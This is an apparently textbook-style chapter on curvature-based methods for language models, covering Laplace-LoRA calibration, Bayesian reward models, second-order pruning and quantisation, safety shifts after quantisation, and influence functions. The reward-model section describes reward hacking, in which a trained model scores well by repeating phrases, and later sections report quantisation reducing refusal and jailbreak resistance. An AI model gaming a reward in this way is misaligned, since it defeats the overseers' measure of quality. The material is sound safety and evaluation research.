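A Laplace approximation over all the weights of a large language model takes too much computation, so most current work covers only the weights added in fine-tuning. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small addition BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, applied the Laplace approximation to these additions and called the method Laplace-LoRA. For the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, the approximation covers about 6 million added weights.

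The method starts from an ordinary fine-tuned model and computes a K-FAC approximation of the Fisher matrix. It chooses the prior precision using the model evidence, so it needs no held-out data for tuning, and it predicts with the linearised network. But it treats the frozen weights as known exactly, so its error bars leave out any uncertainty about what the model learned in pretraining.

LoRA has the same kind of valley as the two-weight network. Multiplying B by any invertible matrix and A by that matrix's inverse leaves BA unchanged. At rank 8, a common choice, each adapted matrix therefore has 64 flat directions. Linearisation keeps these directions from affecting the predictions. K-FAC also treats A and B as separate layers, which hides the flat directions.

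Most tests of Laplace-LoRA measure calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) define in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*. To calculate it, researchers group answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. If a bin holds 100 answers, each given with 90 per cent confidence, and 70 are right, its gap is 20 percentage points.

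The natural alternative to the Laplace approximation is temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by one number chosen on held-out data. The Laplace approximation instead softens each prediction by an amount that depends on the input. If its error bars were equally wide for every input, the two methods would have nearly the same effect.

Lin, Guan and colleagues (*Bayesian-LoRA*, 2026) compared these methods with their own, which learns a distribution over the LoRA weights during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, then tested it on questions from the same source and from others. The table gives some of the calibration errors in percentage points.

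| Test questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 9.8 | 7.2 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 22.2 | 9.4 | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| Computer science | 34.2 | 16.4 | 14.5 | 11.1 |
| Engineering | 38.4 | 16.1 | 12.8 | 20.4 |
| Law | 35.2 | 22.7 | 23.9 | 16.5 |
| Health | 34.2 | 17.4 | 17.6 | 12.9 |

Laplace-LoRA had the lowest error on the questions closest to the training data. On questions further from that data, Laplace-LoRA and temperature scaling both improved greatly on ordinary fine-tuning, though temperature scaling's results varied by about 5 points between runs. The model answered only 37 per cent of the law questions correctly, and even with Laplace-LoRA its confidence was off by an average of 24 points.

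The method also helped on larger models. On mathematics problems, it cut the calibration error of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights from 12.2 to 7.1 points, while temperature scaling cut it to 10.7. For a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active at a time, the error fell from 9.0 to 7.1, while temperature scaling barely changed it. Lin and colleagues' own method did better on both models, with errors of 5.8 and 6.3.

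An independent comparison from June 2026, *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, is less favourable. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues point out that many of the usual tests leave little for fine-tuning to improve. On ARC-Challenge, for example, fine-tuning raised a Qwen model's accuracy only from 91.2 to 91.8 per cent. In such tests, a complicated method mostly recalibrates the model's existing predictions, and temperature scaling was competitive with two leading Bayesian methods.

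Samplawski and colleagues also varied the amount of fine-tuning data. Bayesian methods had an advantage with little data, but the results of all the methods converged as the training set grew. When the researchers added heavy noise to medical images, models with ordinary fine-tuning still gave wrong answers with high confidence, while Laplace-LoRA and other Bayesian methods produced less confident predictions. Temperature scaling also reduced confidence and was again competitive.

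Laplace-LoRA performed inconsistently across the datasets and needed far more memory at prediction time than the other methods. It also did worse than other Bayesian methods when researchers used the model's uncertainty to choose which examples people should label next. These runs began with only 10 labelled examples, and Samplawski and colleagues suspect that so few gave a poor estimate of the curvature. Laplace-LoRA may therefore be least reliable on small datasets, where Bayesian methods have the most to offer. Samplawski and colleagues recommend collecting held-out data and using temperature scaling for anyone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier.

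### Why crude curvature matrices often do well

If detailed curvature were the source of the benefit, cruder matrices should give clearly worse error bars. Often they don't. In Lin and colleagues' tests on questions from the training source, a version of Laplace-LoRA restricted to the last layer had a lower calibration error than the full version on three of six datasets and a higher one on the other three. (On unfamiliar questions, they report much larger errors for the last-layer version. But its log-likelihood there was about as good as the full version's on most subjects, which is hard to reconcile with such poor calibration.)

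One reason is that a crude matrix can remove the valley that causes underfitting. If we treat the two-weight network's layers separately, both precisions are 101. Sampled Laplace then gives the correct mean of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.14 instead of 0.10. If we fix a and leave only b uncertain, the standard deviation is 0.10, almost exactly right. Roy and colleagues likewise suggest that approximations covering fewer weights do well because they contain fewer redundant directions.

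Another reason is that the prior dominates in most directions. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) points out that most eigenvalues are near zero, so the damped inverse is close to a constant, 1/α, in most directions. The paper replaces the whole covariance with the identity matrix, so the variance becomes the squared length of the output gradient. Computing this takes only one forward and one backward pass, and no training data.

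They fine-tuned a small language model on messages from 20 newsgroups and ranked test messages by uncertainty. The identity matrix gave nearly the same ranking as curvature from all the training data, with a rank correlation of 0.979 (1 would be perfect agreement). Curvature from only one family of groups matched that ranking less closely, with correlations of 0.920 to 0.962. It also made the model look too certain about that family. With curvature from the computing groups, the uncertainty on computing messages was only 28 per cent of its expected level relative to the other subjects. This matters for language models whose training data are not public, because outsiders must estimate curvature from other text.

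A low-rank approximation keeps only the largest eigenvalues, and some versions give every other direction zero variance. *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (Fifen, Karambal and Hennig, 2026) shows that this makes the model overconfident, because the flat directions it leaves out are the ones with the largest variance. The paper restores the missing variance mainly by giving all the unexplored directions one shared value. For an image classifier with 11,878 weights, small enough to compute the full matrix, the corrected method matched the full Laplace approximation in log-likelihood and calibration to within statistical error.

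Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from two simpler ingredients, the output gradient and the overall scale set by the prior. Antorán and colleagues' results support this, since their large gains came from changing only the prior precision. The success of temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, also supports this for calibration near the training data. Better curvature can still matter. Grünefeld and colleagues compared both methods on small non-linear regression problems with a sampling method that needs far more computation. The full Laplace approximation reached a rank correlation of 0.97, while the identity matrix reached 0.81.

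### Laplace reward models

Error bars can also be used to restrain optimisation, which is more demanding. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, then select or train a language model to get high scores from it. The reward model makes mistakes, and strong optimisation produces responses that score well because of those mistakes, a problem called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

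*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a reward model overrating a bad answer. After long training against the reward model, a language model answered a question about generous companies by repeating phrases such as "quality and quality". The reward model scored the answer 7.1, while a larger "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgement, scored it −0.9.

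Their remedy applies Laplace-LoRA to the reward model and subtracts a penalty from each score. The penalty is either the standard deviation or the variance of the score, multiplied by a constant the user chooses. They tested it with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. A language model with 1.4 billion weights wrote 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a reward model with 70 million weights scored them. Without a penalty, the gold score of the chosen responses began to fall when n was large. Both versions of the penalty gave considerably better results and performed about equally well. Averaging several separately trained reward models also clearly beat using one.

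This evidence is encouraging but limited. The models were small, and another network replaced the human judges. Best-of-n only chooses among responses the language model already writes, while reinforcement learning can push the model towards text it would otherwise almost never produce. Yang and colleagues did not test the penalty under reinforcement learning.

Whether the penalty catches a bad response can depend on the prior precision α. Suppose a reward model computes ux₁ + vx₂, where x₁ is quality and x₂ is length, and both features equal 1 in all 100 training examples. With squared-error loss and unit noise, training can end at u = v = ½. A padded response with quality 0 and length 10 then scores 5. If α is 1, the standard deviation of that score is about 7.1, and a penalty of one standard deviation lowers it to −2.1, below the 1 that a normal response scores. If α is 100, the standard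 deviation is 0.8 and the padded response still scores 4.2 after the penalty. Quality and length never differed in training, so the data cannot determine which precision is right for separating them.

Optimisation also makes errors in the penalty more serious. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model can be accurate on average while optimisation concentrates on the responses that the model overrates most. Similarly, strong optimisation of a penalised score will favour responses that the reward model both overrates and gives narrow error bars. A calibration test on ordinary responses provides little evidence about these cases.

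*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) builds on this approach with a reward model that learns its uncertainty during training instead of having it added afterwards. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses a last-layer Laplace approximation, covering about 512 weights, to choose which pairs of responses to show to human judges. A wrong error bar does less harm here, because it mainly wastes a judge's time.

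### Ranking familiar cases and certifying unfamiliar ones

The evidence best supports using Laplace error bars to rank cases that resemble the training data, for example to decide which answers a person should review first. A ranking doesn't depend on the overall scale of the error bars, and it often stays the same even when they are computed from crude matrices. In the two-weight network, the output gradient is proportional to x, so the inputs rank in the same order whichever covariance is used.

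A stable ranking can still be useless for finding mistakes. Grünefeld and colleagues used their estimates to predict which of a language model's answers were correct. On TruthfulQA, which contains questions with plausible but false answers, their combined estimate scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, it scored close to chance.

Users should use held-out cases from the deployment setting to test whether wrong answers get wider error bars and whether the method beats temperature scaling or the model's own confidence. If the system will act on a fixed threshold, such as answering without review when the standard deviation is below 0.1, the overall scale of the error bars also matters, so users should try several prior precisions, as they would with damping constants.

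Error bars can't guarantee how a model will behave far from its training data, and they don't even detect unfamiliar inputs reliably. Roy and colleagues measured how often a digit classifier was more uncertain about an unfamiliar image than about a digit, where guessing would give 50 per cent. With linearised Laplace, the figure was 76 per cent for pictures of clothing but only 60 per cent for EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. Their random-walk method raised the clothing figure to 91 per cent but the EMNIST figure to only 63 per cent.

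An error bar can also be narrow because small changes in the weights happen not to affect the output. Roy and colleagues give the example f(x) = a·ReLU(bx), the two-weight network with a ReLU unit in the middle. After training at x = 1 with a = b = 1, the network outputs 0 for every negative input, and the gradient of that output with respect to the weights is also 0. Linearised Laplace therefore gives an error bar of exactly zero at x = −5, although the training data included no negative inputs.

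## Choosing which weights to prune or round

Developers compress trained networks so that they need less memory and run on cheaper hardware. Pruning sets some weights to zero. Quantisation rounds weights to a few allowed values, such as the sixteen that 4 bits can encode. Second-order methods use the curvature of the loss to find the deletions or roundings that should do the least damage.

Compression largely determines in advance how far the weights move. Deleting a weight of 0.3 moves it by 0.3, whether or not the quadratic approximation holds that far. People who run the compressed model also tend to rely on safety tests of the original, so they need compression to preserve its refusals and truthfulness as well as its average loss.

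### Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, defined the saliency of a weight as the rise in training loss that results from deleting it. Deleting each weight in turn and measuring the loss would have taken too long, so they estimated saliency from the second-order expansion, with three simplifications:

- Training has converged, so the gradient is zero.
- The loss is nearly quadratic, so the higher-order terms are negligible.
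- The Hessian is diagonal, so the cost of deleting several weights is the sum of their separate costs.

Deleting the weight wᵢ changes it by −wᵢ, so its saliency is ½hᵢᵢwᵢ², where hᵢᵢ is the curvature of the loss along that weight alone. The user trains the network, deletes the weights with the lowest saliency, retrains and repeats.

Accounting for curvature corrects a mistake that simpler methods make. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx at a = 10 and b = 0.1, a method that deletes the smallest weight would remove b. But the curvature is 100 along b and 0.01 along a, so both weights have a saliency of 0.5. This is correct because deleting either weight reduces the output to 0 and raises the loss to 0.5.

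If training stopped early, the missing gradient term can change whether deleting a weight raises or lowers the loss. Suppose a weight of 0.1 has curvature 1, which gives a saliency of 0.005. Deleting it lowers the loss by 0.005 if the slope is 0.1, and raises the loss by 0.015 if the slope is −0.1.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a network with 2,578 weights that read handwritten digits. The predicted loss matched the actual loss until they had deleted about 800 weights, or 30 per cent. Beyond that, the actual loss rose faster than predicted, which they attributed to the off-diagonal and higher-order terms that the method ignores. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 weights and keep almost the same performance.

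Optimal Brain Damage (1990) reports using saliency to find and remove a whole layer from an earlier network with 10,000 weights. The squared error on the training data rose tenfold, but the network misclassified fewer test digits. So the loss was already a poor guide to behaviour in 1990, though here it made the pruned network look worse than it was.

### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, found that the Hessian was far from diagonal in every problem they examined. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, keeps the whole matrix and adjusts the remaining weights to make up for each deletion. The formula follows in four steps:

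1. Deleting wᵢ requires dᵢ = −wᵢ. The other entries of d are free.
2. Choose them to minimise ½dᵀHd. At the minimum, the slope Hd must be zero for every free weight, so Hd = −c eᵢ, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere.
3. Multiplying by the inverse gives d = −c H⁻¹eᵢ. Its entry i must equal −wᵢ, so c = wᵢ/[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ.
4. Substituting c gives the adjustment and its cost:

d = −(wᵢ/[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ) H⁻¹eᵢ and cost = wᵢ²/(2[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ).

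Suppose two weights both equal 1, and the Hessian has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it. Optimal Brain Damage predicts that deleting the first weight raises the loss by 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon also adjusts the second weight, from 1 to 1.9. The diagonal entries of the inverse Hessian are about 5.26, so it predicts an increase of 1/(2 × 5.26), or 0.095. The off-diagonal terms can also make the predicted increase larger. For deleting both weights, Optimal Brain Damage adds the separate increases and predicts 1.0, but the full quadratic gives 1.9.

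In a nine-weight network that computes exclusive or (XOR), only Optimal Brain Surgeon reliably deleted an unnecessary weight. In Hassibi and Stork's main example, the other methods deleted weights that the network needed to relearn the task. On three small benchmark problems, Optimal Brain Surgeon cut networks from 58 weights to 14, from 39 to 15, and from 39 to 4 with no loss of accuracy.

The formula assumes the network is at a minimum of the loss, but its ranking of weights can be useful even when the network isn't. In a follow-up, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues pruned networks whose training had stopped at the lowest validation error. Optimal Brain Surgeon reduced the test error further, while Optimal Brain Damage did not.

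### A deletion that the formula gets wrong

Optimal Brain Surgeon needs the inverse Hessian, but Hassibi and Stork acknowledge that the Hessian is normally degenerate. They replace it with the Gauss-Newton matrix and add damping between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴. They report that the method is insensitive to the exact value, and point out that damping also discourages large changes to the weights.

In the two-weight network at a = b = 1, damping does not prevent a large change to the weights. With damping of 0.01, the diagonal entries of the inverse Hessian are about 50.2. Optimal Brain Surgeon therefore predicts that deleting a will raise the loss by about 0.01 if b rises from 1 to 1.99. But the output is ab, so deleting a makes it zero for any b, and the actual loss is 0.5.

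The curved valley is again the cause, because adjusting b can compensate for a small reduction in a but not for removing a. Optimal Brain Damage, which keeps b fixed, correctly predicts 0.5.

Weaker damping makes the prediction worse. In this network the predicted increase in loss is almost equal to the damping constant, so constants in Hassibi and Stork's range would give predicted increases between 0.00000001 and 0.0001 for a deletion that destroys the network. Evaluating the loss once after the deletion would reveal the error.

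### SparseGPT and GPTQ

The main second-order methods for language models avoid this problem by replacing the training loss with a simpler objective. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) prunes weights, and *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds them. Both compress one layer at a time and are designed to preserve that layer's output on a sample of calibration text.

If W is the layer's weight matrix and X contains its inputs on the calibration text, the output is WX. The method looks for compressed weights Ŵ that make the squared error ‖WX − ŴX‖² small. For one row of W, a change d produces a squared error of

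dᵀ(XXᵀ)d.

This error is exactly quadratic in the weights because the layer's output is linear in them. The linear term is exactly zero because the error is at its minimum, zero, at the original weights. The Hessian is 2XXᵀ, which depends only on the layer's inputs. Of the four assumptions behind second-order tools, only the Hessian's invertibility can still fail, and both methods add damping to ensure it. GPTQ adds 1 per cent of the average diagonal entry to each diagonal entry.

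In the two-weight network, deleting a changes the first layer's output from 1 to 0. Because b is in another layer, it cannot appear to compensate for this change, and the method counts the full squared error of 1.

SparseGPT works through each layer as follows:

1. Run the calibration text through the network, collect the layer's inputs, and invert the damped matrix XXᵀ.
2. Take the next 128 columns of W, where each column holds the weights that read one input. Mark the weights with the lowest cost under the Surgeon formula, up to the target share.
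3. Go through these columns from left to right. Set each marked weight to zero, and use the Surgeon formula to adjust the weights to its right in the same row.
4. Freeze the finished column and remove its input from the inverse matrix, which takes one cheap elimination step.
5. After the last column, go on to the next layer.

Adjusting every remaining weight would compensate better, but each row would then need its own matrix inversions. Adjusting only the weights to the right lets all the rows share one sequence of inverses.

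GPTQ follows the same order, but it rounds every weight in a column and adjusts the columns to the right to compensate for the rounding error. Suppose a row has two weights of 0.4, the allowed values are whole numbers, and XXᵀ has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it. Rounding each weight to the nearest value gives 0 and 0, with a squared output error of 0.61. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0, raises the second by 0.9 × 0.4 to 0.76, and rounds that to 1. The second weight is now further from its original value, but the squared output error falls to 0.09.

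Frantar and colleagues found that numerical errors from repeated updates could give the inverse matrix negative eigenvalues, after which the algorithm pushed the remaining weights in wrong directions. This almost always happened in at least a few layers of models with more than a few billion weights. They solved the problem by computing the required parts of the inverse in advance with a more stable method.

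Both methods preserve the average loss well. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. When GPTQ rounded OPT-175B, an openly released language model with 175 billion weights, to 4 bits, perplexity rose from 8.34 to 8.37. Rounding each weight to the nearest value raised it to 10.54. When SparseGPT deleted half of the same model's weights, perplexity fell slightly, from 8.35 to 8.21. Deleting the smallest half instead raised it above 40,000. Perplexity rose more in small models. Deleting half the weights with SparseGPT raised it from 27.7 to 36.9 in the version with 125 million weights.

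### What a layer's output leaves out

The layer-wise problem is exactly quadratic, so the main risk is in using it as a stand-in for the whole model's behaviour. The two differ in at least three ways.

The calibration text determines which inputs affect the choice of weights. Both methods used 128 random passages of 2,048 tokens from C4, a collection of web pages. Suppose a layer computes ux₁ + vx₂, with u = 0.1 and v = 1. The input x₁ is always 1, while x₂ is 1 for one token in 1,000 and 0 otherwise. Averaged over tokens, deleting u adds about 0.01 to the squared output error, and deleting v adds about 0.001. GPTQ's level of damping would raise the second figure to about 0.006. The method therefore deletes v, although v is ten times larger than u and deleting it changes the output by 1 whenever x₂ is 1. If x₂ marks a rare kind of dangerous request, random web pages may contain hardly any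 examples of it.

The squared error also gives every output of a layer the same importance. Later layers may discard one output and amplify another, so a small error in the layer can have a large effect on the model's answer.

Finally, the method ignores interactions between layers. Using a random-vector test, Granziol and Juarev found strong curvature between layers, and they name GPTQ among the methods that discard it. This may not matter much for 4-bit rounding, since interactions between layers added little to the rise in loss in Hu and colleagues' measurements on Llama 3.2 1B.

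The original experiments do not show how much these gaps matter for safety. Frantar and Alistarh tested perplexity and accuracy on general benchmarks. Frantar and colleagues ran similar tests and wrote that the effects of compression on secondary measures, particularly bias, needed thorough study.

### Refusal after quantisation

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) compared 45 compressed versions of six language models, each with at most about 7 billion weights, with the originals or their nearest available equivalents. He measured quality partly with BERTScore, which compares a model's text with a reference text, and safety with tests of refusal, truthfulness, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

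Eleven of the versions used GPTQ or AWQ, another 4-bit method that relies on calibration data. In seven of these, refusal of harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points while quality held steady or improved. The table gives the changes in points.

| Model | Method | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
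| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

The exact sizes of the changes depend on how refusals are counted. With a language model as judge, the largest change under GPTQ was 51 points. A second judge relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 90 per cent of them. Every version classified as dangerous using the first judge's labels was still classified as dangerous using the second's. Agreement was 98 per cent for social bias but only 74 per cent for truthfulness, so the truthfulness results are less certain.

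By contrast, formats with about 5 bits or more in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, changed refusal by less than 3 points. Quality did not consistently predict safety. Kadadekar paired each quality measure with each safety measure, 36 pairs in all. In every pair, the two measures rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others.

*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar mismatch in medical tests. Rounding to 4 bits cut the share of harmful medical requests that Qwen2.5-7B refused from 37.3 to 30.7 per cent, although its accuracy on medical questions held up best of the five models. The choice of model affected refusal rates more than rounding did, since they ranged from 10 to 75 per cent before compression.

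Rounding can also leave safety intact or increase refusal. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites 2024 work in which moderate 4-bit rounding sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) found shifts in both directions with one simple rounding method that uses no calibration text. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0 per cent of 400 jailbreak prompts before rounding and 34.8 per cent after it. The rounded model also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

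Qwen2.5-3B became less safe in a different test, in which Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to a harmful request and let the model continue. According to an automatic judge, the share of harmful continuations rose from 18.0 to 24.2 per cent. By Kaya's own labels, it rose by 19 points, with a wide margin of error. The model showed no significant change on the jailbreak prompts, and Qwen3-4B showed none in either test.

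Kadadekar found that compressing Llama 3.2 3B with GPTQ lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests by 21 points, while Kaya found that it lowered the model's compliance rate on jailbreaks by 5 points. These results seem to conflict, but both can be right because the two studies used different prompts. They probably also used different software and settings, which can produce different rounding errors even when the method is GPTQ in both cases.

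All these measurements concern rounding, so they offer little assurance about pruned models. Deleting half of a model's weights can do more damage than rounding. On the OPT model with 1.3 billion weights, pruning 50 per cent of the weights with SparseGPT raised perplexity from 14.6 to 17.5, while rounding to 4 bits with GPTQ raised it to 15.5.

### Why a small change in loss can hide a change in refusal

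Kaya's other experiments help explain why the loss is such a poor guide. He took the rounding error of each shifted model and added half of it, twice it, or its negative to the original weights. He also tried random errors of the same size.

Half the rounding error raised Llama's loss on reference text by 0.005 per token, about an eighth of the 0.038 increase from the full error. But compliance with jailbreaks still fell by 5.8 points, more than half of the drop from the full error. A user who checked only the loss would probably not have noticed the change.

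The Taylor expansion suggests a reason. Halving a short step in the weights cuts a quadratic change to a quarter, but a linear change only to half. Training pushes the loss towards a stationary point, but the refusal rate on a particular set of prompts need not be stationary there, so it can have a large linear term where the loss has almost none.

Two more of Kaya's results fit this explanation. A linear term changes sign when the step is reversed, and adding the opposite of the rounding error moved both models the other way, although neither reversal was significant by itself. A linear term averages to zero over random directions, and the random errors shifted behaviour by only 0.4 and −1.1 points on average, even though individual random errors moved Llama by between −7.3 and +6.5 points.

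So the number of bits and the size of the error are poor predictors of the direction of the shift, which depends on the particular error. Second-order methods choose that error to preserve a different quantity.

### Memorised text, arithmetic and low curvature

Second-order pruning relies on the estimate that removing a low-curvature weight will raise the loss only slightly. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested what low-curvature directions contribute to a language model. They used K-FAC to split the weight matrices in three late layers of OLMo-2 7B into components and ranked these by curvature. They kept the top components, which together accounted for 60 per cent of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

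The edit nearly eliminated the recitation of memorised text. The original model could complete 99.9 per cent of a set of memorised training passages word for word, and the edited model 3.4 per cent. For famous quotations, the figure fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Accuracy kept, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
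| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |

In one arithmetic problem, the edited model reproduced the original's reasoning exactly, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Recall of rare facts suffered most. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 per cent relative to the original, while accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, barely changed.

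Averaging can explain these losses, as it did for the rare input x₂. Memorising one passage can make the loss on that passage very sensitive to certain weights, but this curvature almost disappears when averaged over all the data. Directions that many examples use still have high average curvature. A direction with low average curvature may therefore still be used, but only for a few inputs.

The edit is only partly comparable to ordinary pruning. Merullo and colleagues selected components by curvature alone, whereas Optimal Brain Damage also considers the size of the weights it removes. The components they removed held 40 per cent of the curvature in the edited matrices, so they were far from perfectly flat, and perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8. The results do not apply to directions that are flat because of an exact symmetry. Merullo and colleagues caution that arithmetic may depend on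 precise, specialised mechanisms rather than memorised answers.

Removing low-curvature components can even improve a network. An image classifier trained with 10 per cent wrong labels reproduced 82 per cent of those labels before a similar edit and 3.5 per cent after it, while its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. The rare cases in that classifier were mistakes, but in a safety-trained model they may include the refusal of an unusual, dangerous request. Merullo and colleagues did not test refusal, so whether it behaves like rare facts or like logical reasoning is unknown.

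### Checks before reusing earlier safety results

A compressed model needs its own safety tests, with the original's results available as a baseline. The comparison should use the exact file people will run, with a record of the compression method, software, settings and calibration data. The calibration data matter especially if compression includes further training. *Q-resafe* (2025) separately tests the safety of models quantised using ordinary task data, ten examples that encourage obedience, and openly harmful examples.

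1. Give both models the same prompts with the same settings, and compare the rates of harmful, truthful or biased answers. Individual answers change too easily to be informative. In Kaya's test with supplied reply openings, 8-bit rounding changed the label of 3 to 10 per cent of answers without a significant change in any model's overall rate. An 8-bit version is therefore a useful control.
2. Choose the largest acceptable shift in advance, and use enough prompts to rule out a larger one. Kaya's 400 jailbreak prompts measured the Llama shift to within about 4 points either way. Narrowing that to 1 point would take about 6,400 prompts if the same share of answers changed.
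3. Include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, replies with a compliant opening, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Any one of these alone could have missed a shift that Kaya found.
4. Test rare facts, rare languages and unusual dangers separately, because an average can hide them. Even if none of 400 answers in a category is harmful, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75 per cent.
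5. Use perplexity and quality scores to reject broken models, but not to approve working ones. Kaya's GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-3B had an enormous loss, which showed at once that the compression had failed.

Measuring a model's internal activations can't replace these tests either. Earlier research found that refusal depends largely on one direction in those activations. In Kadadekar's GPTQ and AWQ versions, that direction stayed almost the same (cosine similarity above 0.97), even where refusal had collapsed. Kaya found that rounding moved activations along this direction both in models whose behaviour changed and in some whose behaviour didn't.

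If a 4-bit version fails, 8 bits is the natural fallback where memory allows. None of Kaya's 8-bit versions showed a significant shift after correction for multiple tests, and Kadadekar's 8-bit versions changed refusal rates by at most 2.6 points. These were small models, so the 8-bit version of a larger model still needs to be compared with the original.

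## Working out what an influence score estimates

A developer can see the effect of deleting a weight by running the model once, but seeing the effect of deleting a training example requires retraining, which takes too much compute to repeat for every example. Influence functions instead estimate this effect from gradients and curvature at the trained weights. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to machine learning in 2017.

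### Deriving the formula

Let J(w) be the average loss over N training examples, and let ℓ(w) be the loss on one of them. Lowering that example's weight by ε means minimising J(w) − εℓ(w), and ε = 1/N removes the example entirely. The derivation follows the minimum, w(ε), as ε grows from zero:

1. At the minimum, the gradient is zero, so ∇J(w(ε)) − ε∇ℓ(w(ε)) = 0. At ε = 0, this assumes that training reached a stationary point.
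2. The implicit function theorem applies if the second derivatives are continuous and the Hessian H of J can be inverted at w(0). The equation then has exactly one solution near w(0) for each small ε, and the solution moves smoothly as ε changes.
3. Differentiating the equation and setting ε to zero gives Hw′(0) − ∇ℓ = 0, so w′(0) = H⁻¹∇ℓ.
4. Following this straight line as far as ε = 1/N changes the weights by (1/N)H⁻¹∇ℓ. This assumes that the true path of the minimum hardly bends over that distance.
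5. Let q be the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a test question. If q is nearly linear over the step, it changes by

(1/N) ∇qᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ.

Software adds one more assumption when it replaces H with a damped or approximate matrix.

Textbook versions also assume that the loss is strictly convex, which is false for neural networks. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues prove in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that an invertible Hessian is enough. If the Hessian is not invertible, they hold the weights fixed along the flat directions and apply the theorem to the remaining directions, which gives the same answer as using the pseudo-inverse. But strict convexity also guaranteed that every retraining run would end at the same minimum. Without it, the theorem guarantees only that there is a stationary point near the old weights, and retraining may end somewhere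 else.

### Removing one target from the two-weight network

Suppose we train the two-weight network f(x) = abx on ten examples, all at x = 1, with targets that average 1, and training ends at a = b = 1. One target is 2 and the other nine add up to 8, so retraining without the 2 moves the output at x = 1 from 1 to 8/9, a change of −0.111.

The gradient on the removed example is (ab − 2)(b, a), which is (−1, −1). The curvature in that direction is 2, so the pseudo-inverse halves the gradient. Dividing by ten, the number of examples, gives a change of −0.05 in each weight, and therefore −0.10 in the output. This estimate is slightly too small because H still includes the removed example. The remaining nine examples supply only nine tenths of the curvature, so the corrected change in the output is −0.10 / 0.9, or about −0.111.

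Damping of 2 raises the curvature from 2 to 4 and halves the estimate to −0.05.

The flat direction (1, −1) does no harm here because every training gradient in this network is perpendicular to it. In any network, moving along a direction where the Gauss-Newton matrix has exactly zero curvature leaves the outputs on all training inputs unchanged to first order, so no training gradient has a component along that direction. This is not guaranteed for nearly flat directions, or when an approximation to the matrix has eigenvectors that point in the wrong directions.

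### Five gaps between the score and retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured why influence estimates for neural networks disagree with leave-one-out retraining. They trained each network, picked 20 random training examples, and produced a chain of models for each deletion. Each model in the chain differs from the previous one in one respect, which gives five gaps:

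- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original random weights and continuing from the trained weights.
- The proximity gap appears when continued training includes a penalty for moving away from the trained weights. Damping has the same effect as this penalty.
- The non-convergence gap appears when the training loss gives way to one that the current weights already minimise, so that the effect of unfinished training disappears.
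- The linearisation error comes from replacing the network with a linear function of its weights and the loss with a quadratic.
- The solver error comes from inverting the curvature matrix only approximately. Bae and colleagues used LiSSA, a standard iterative method.

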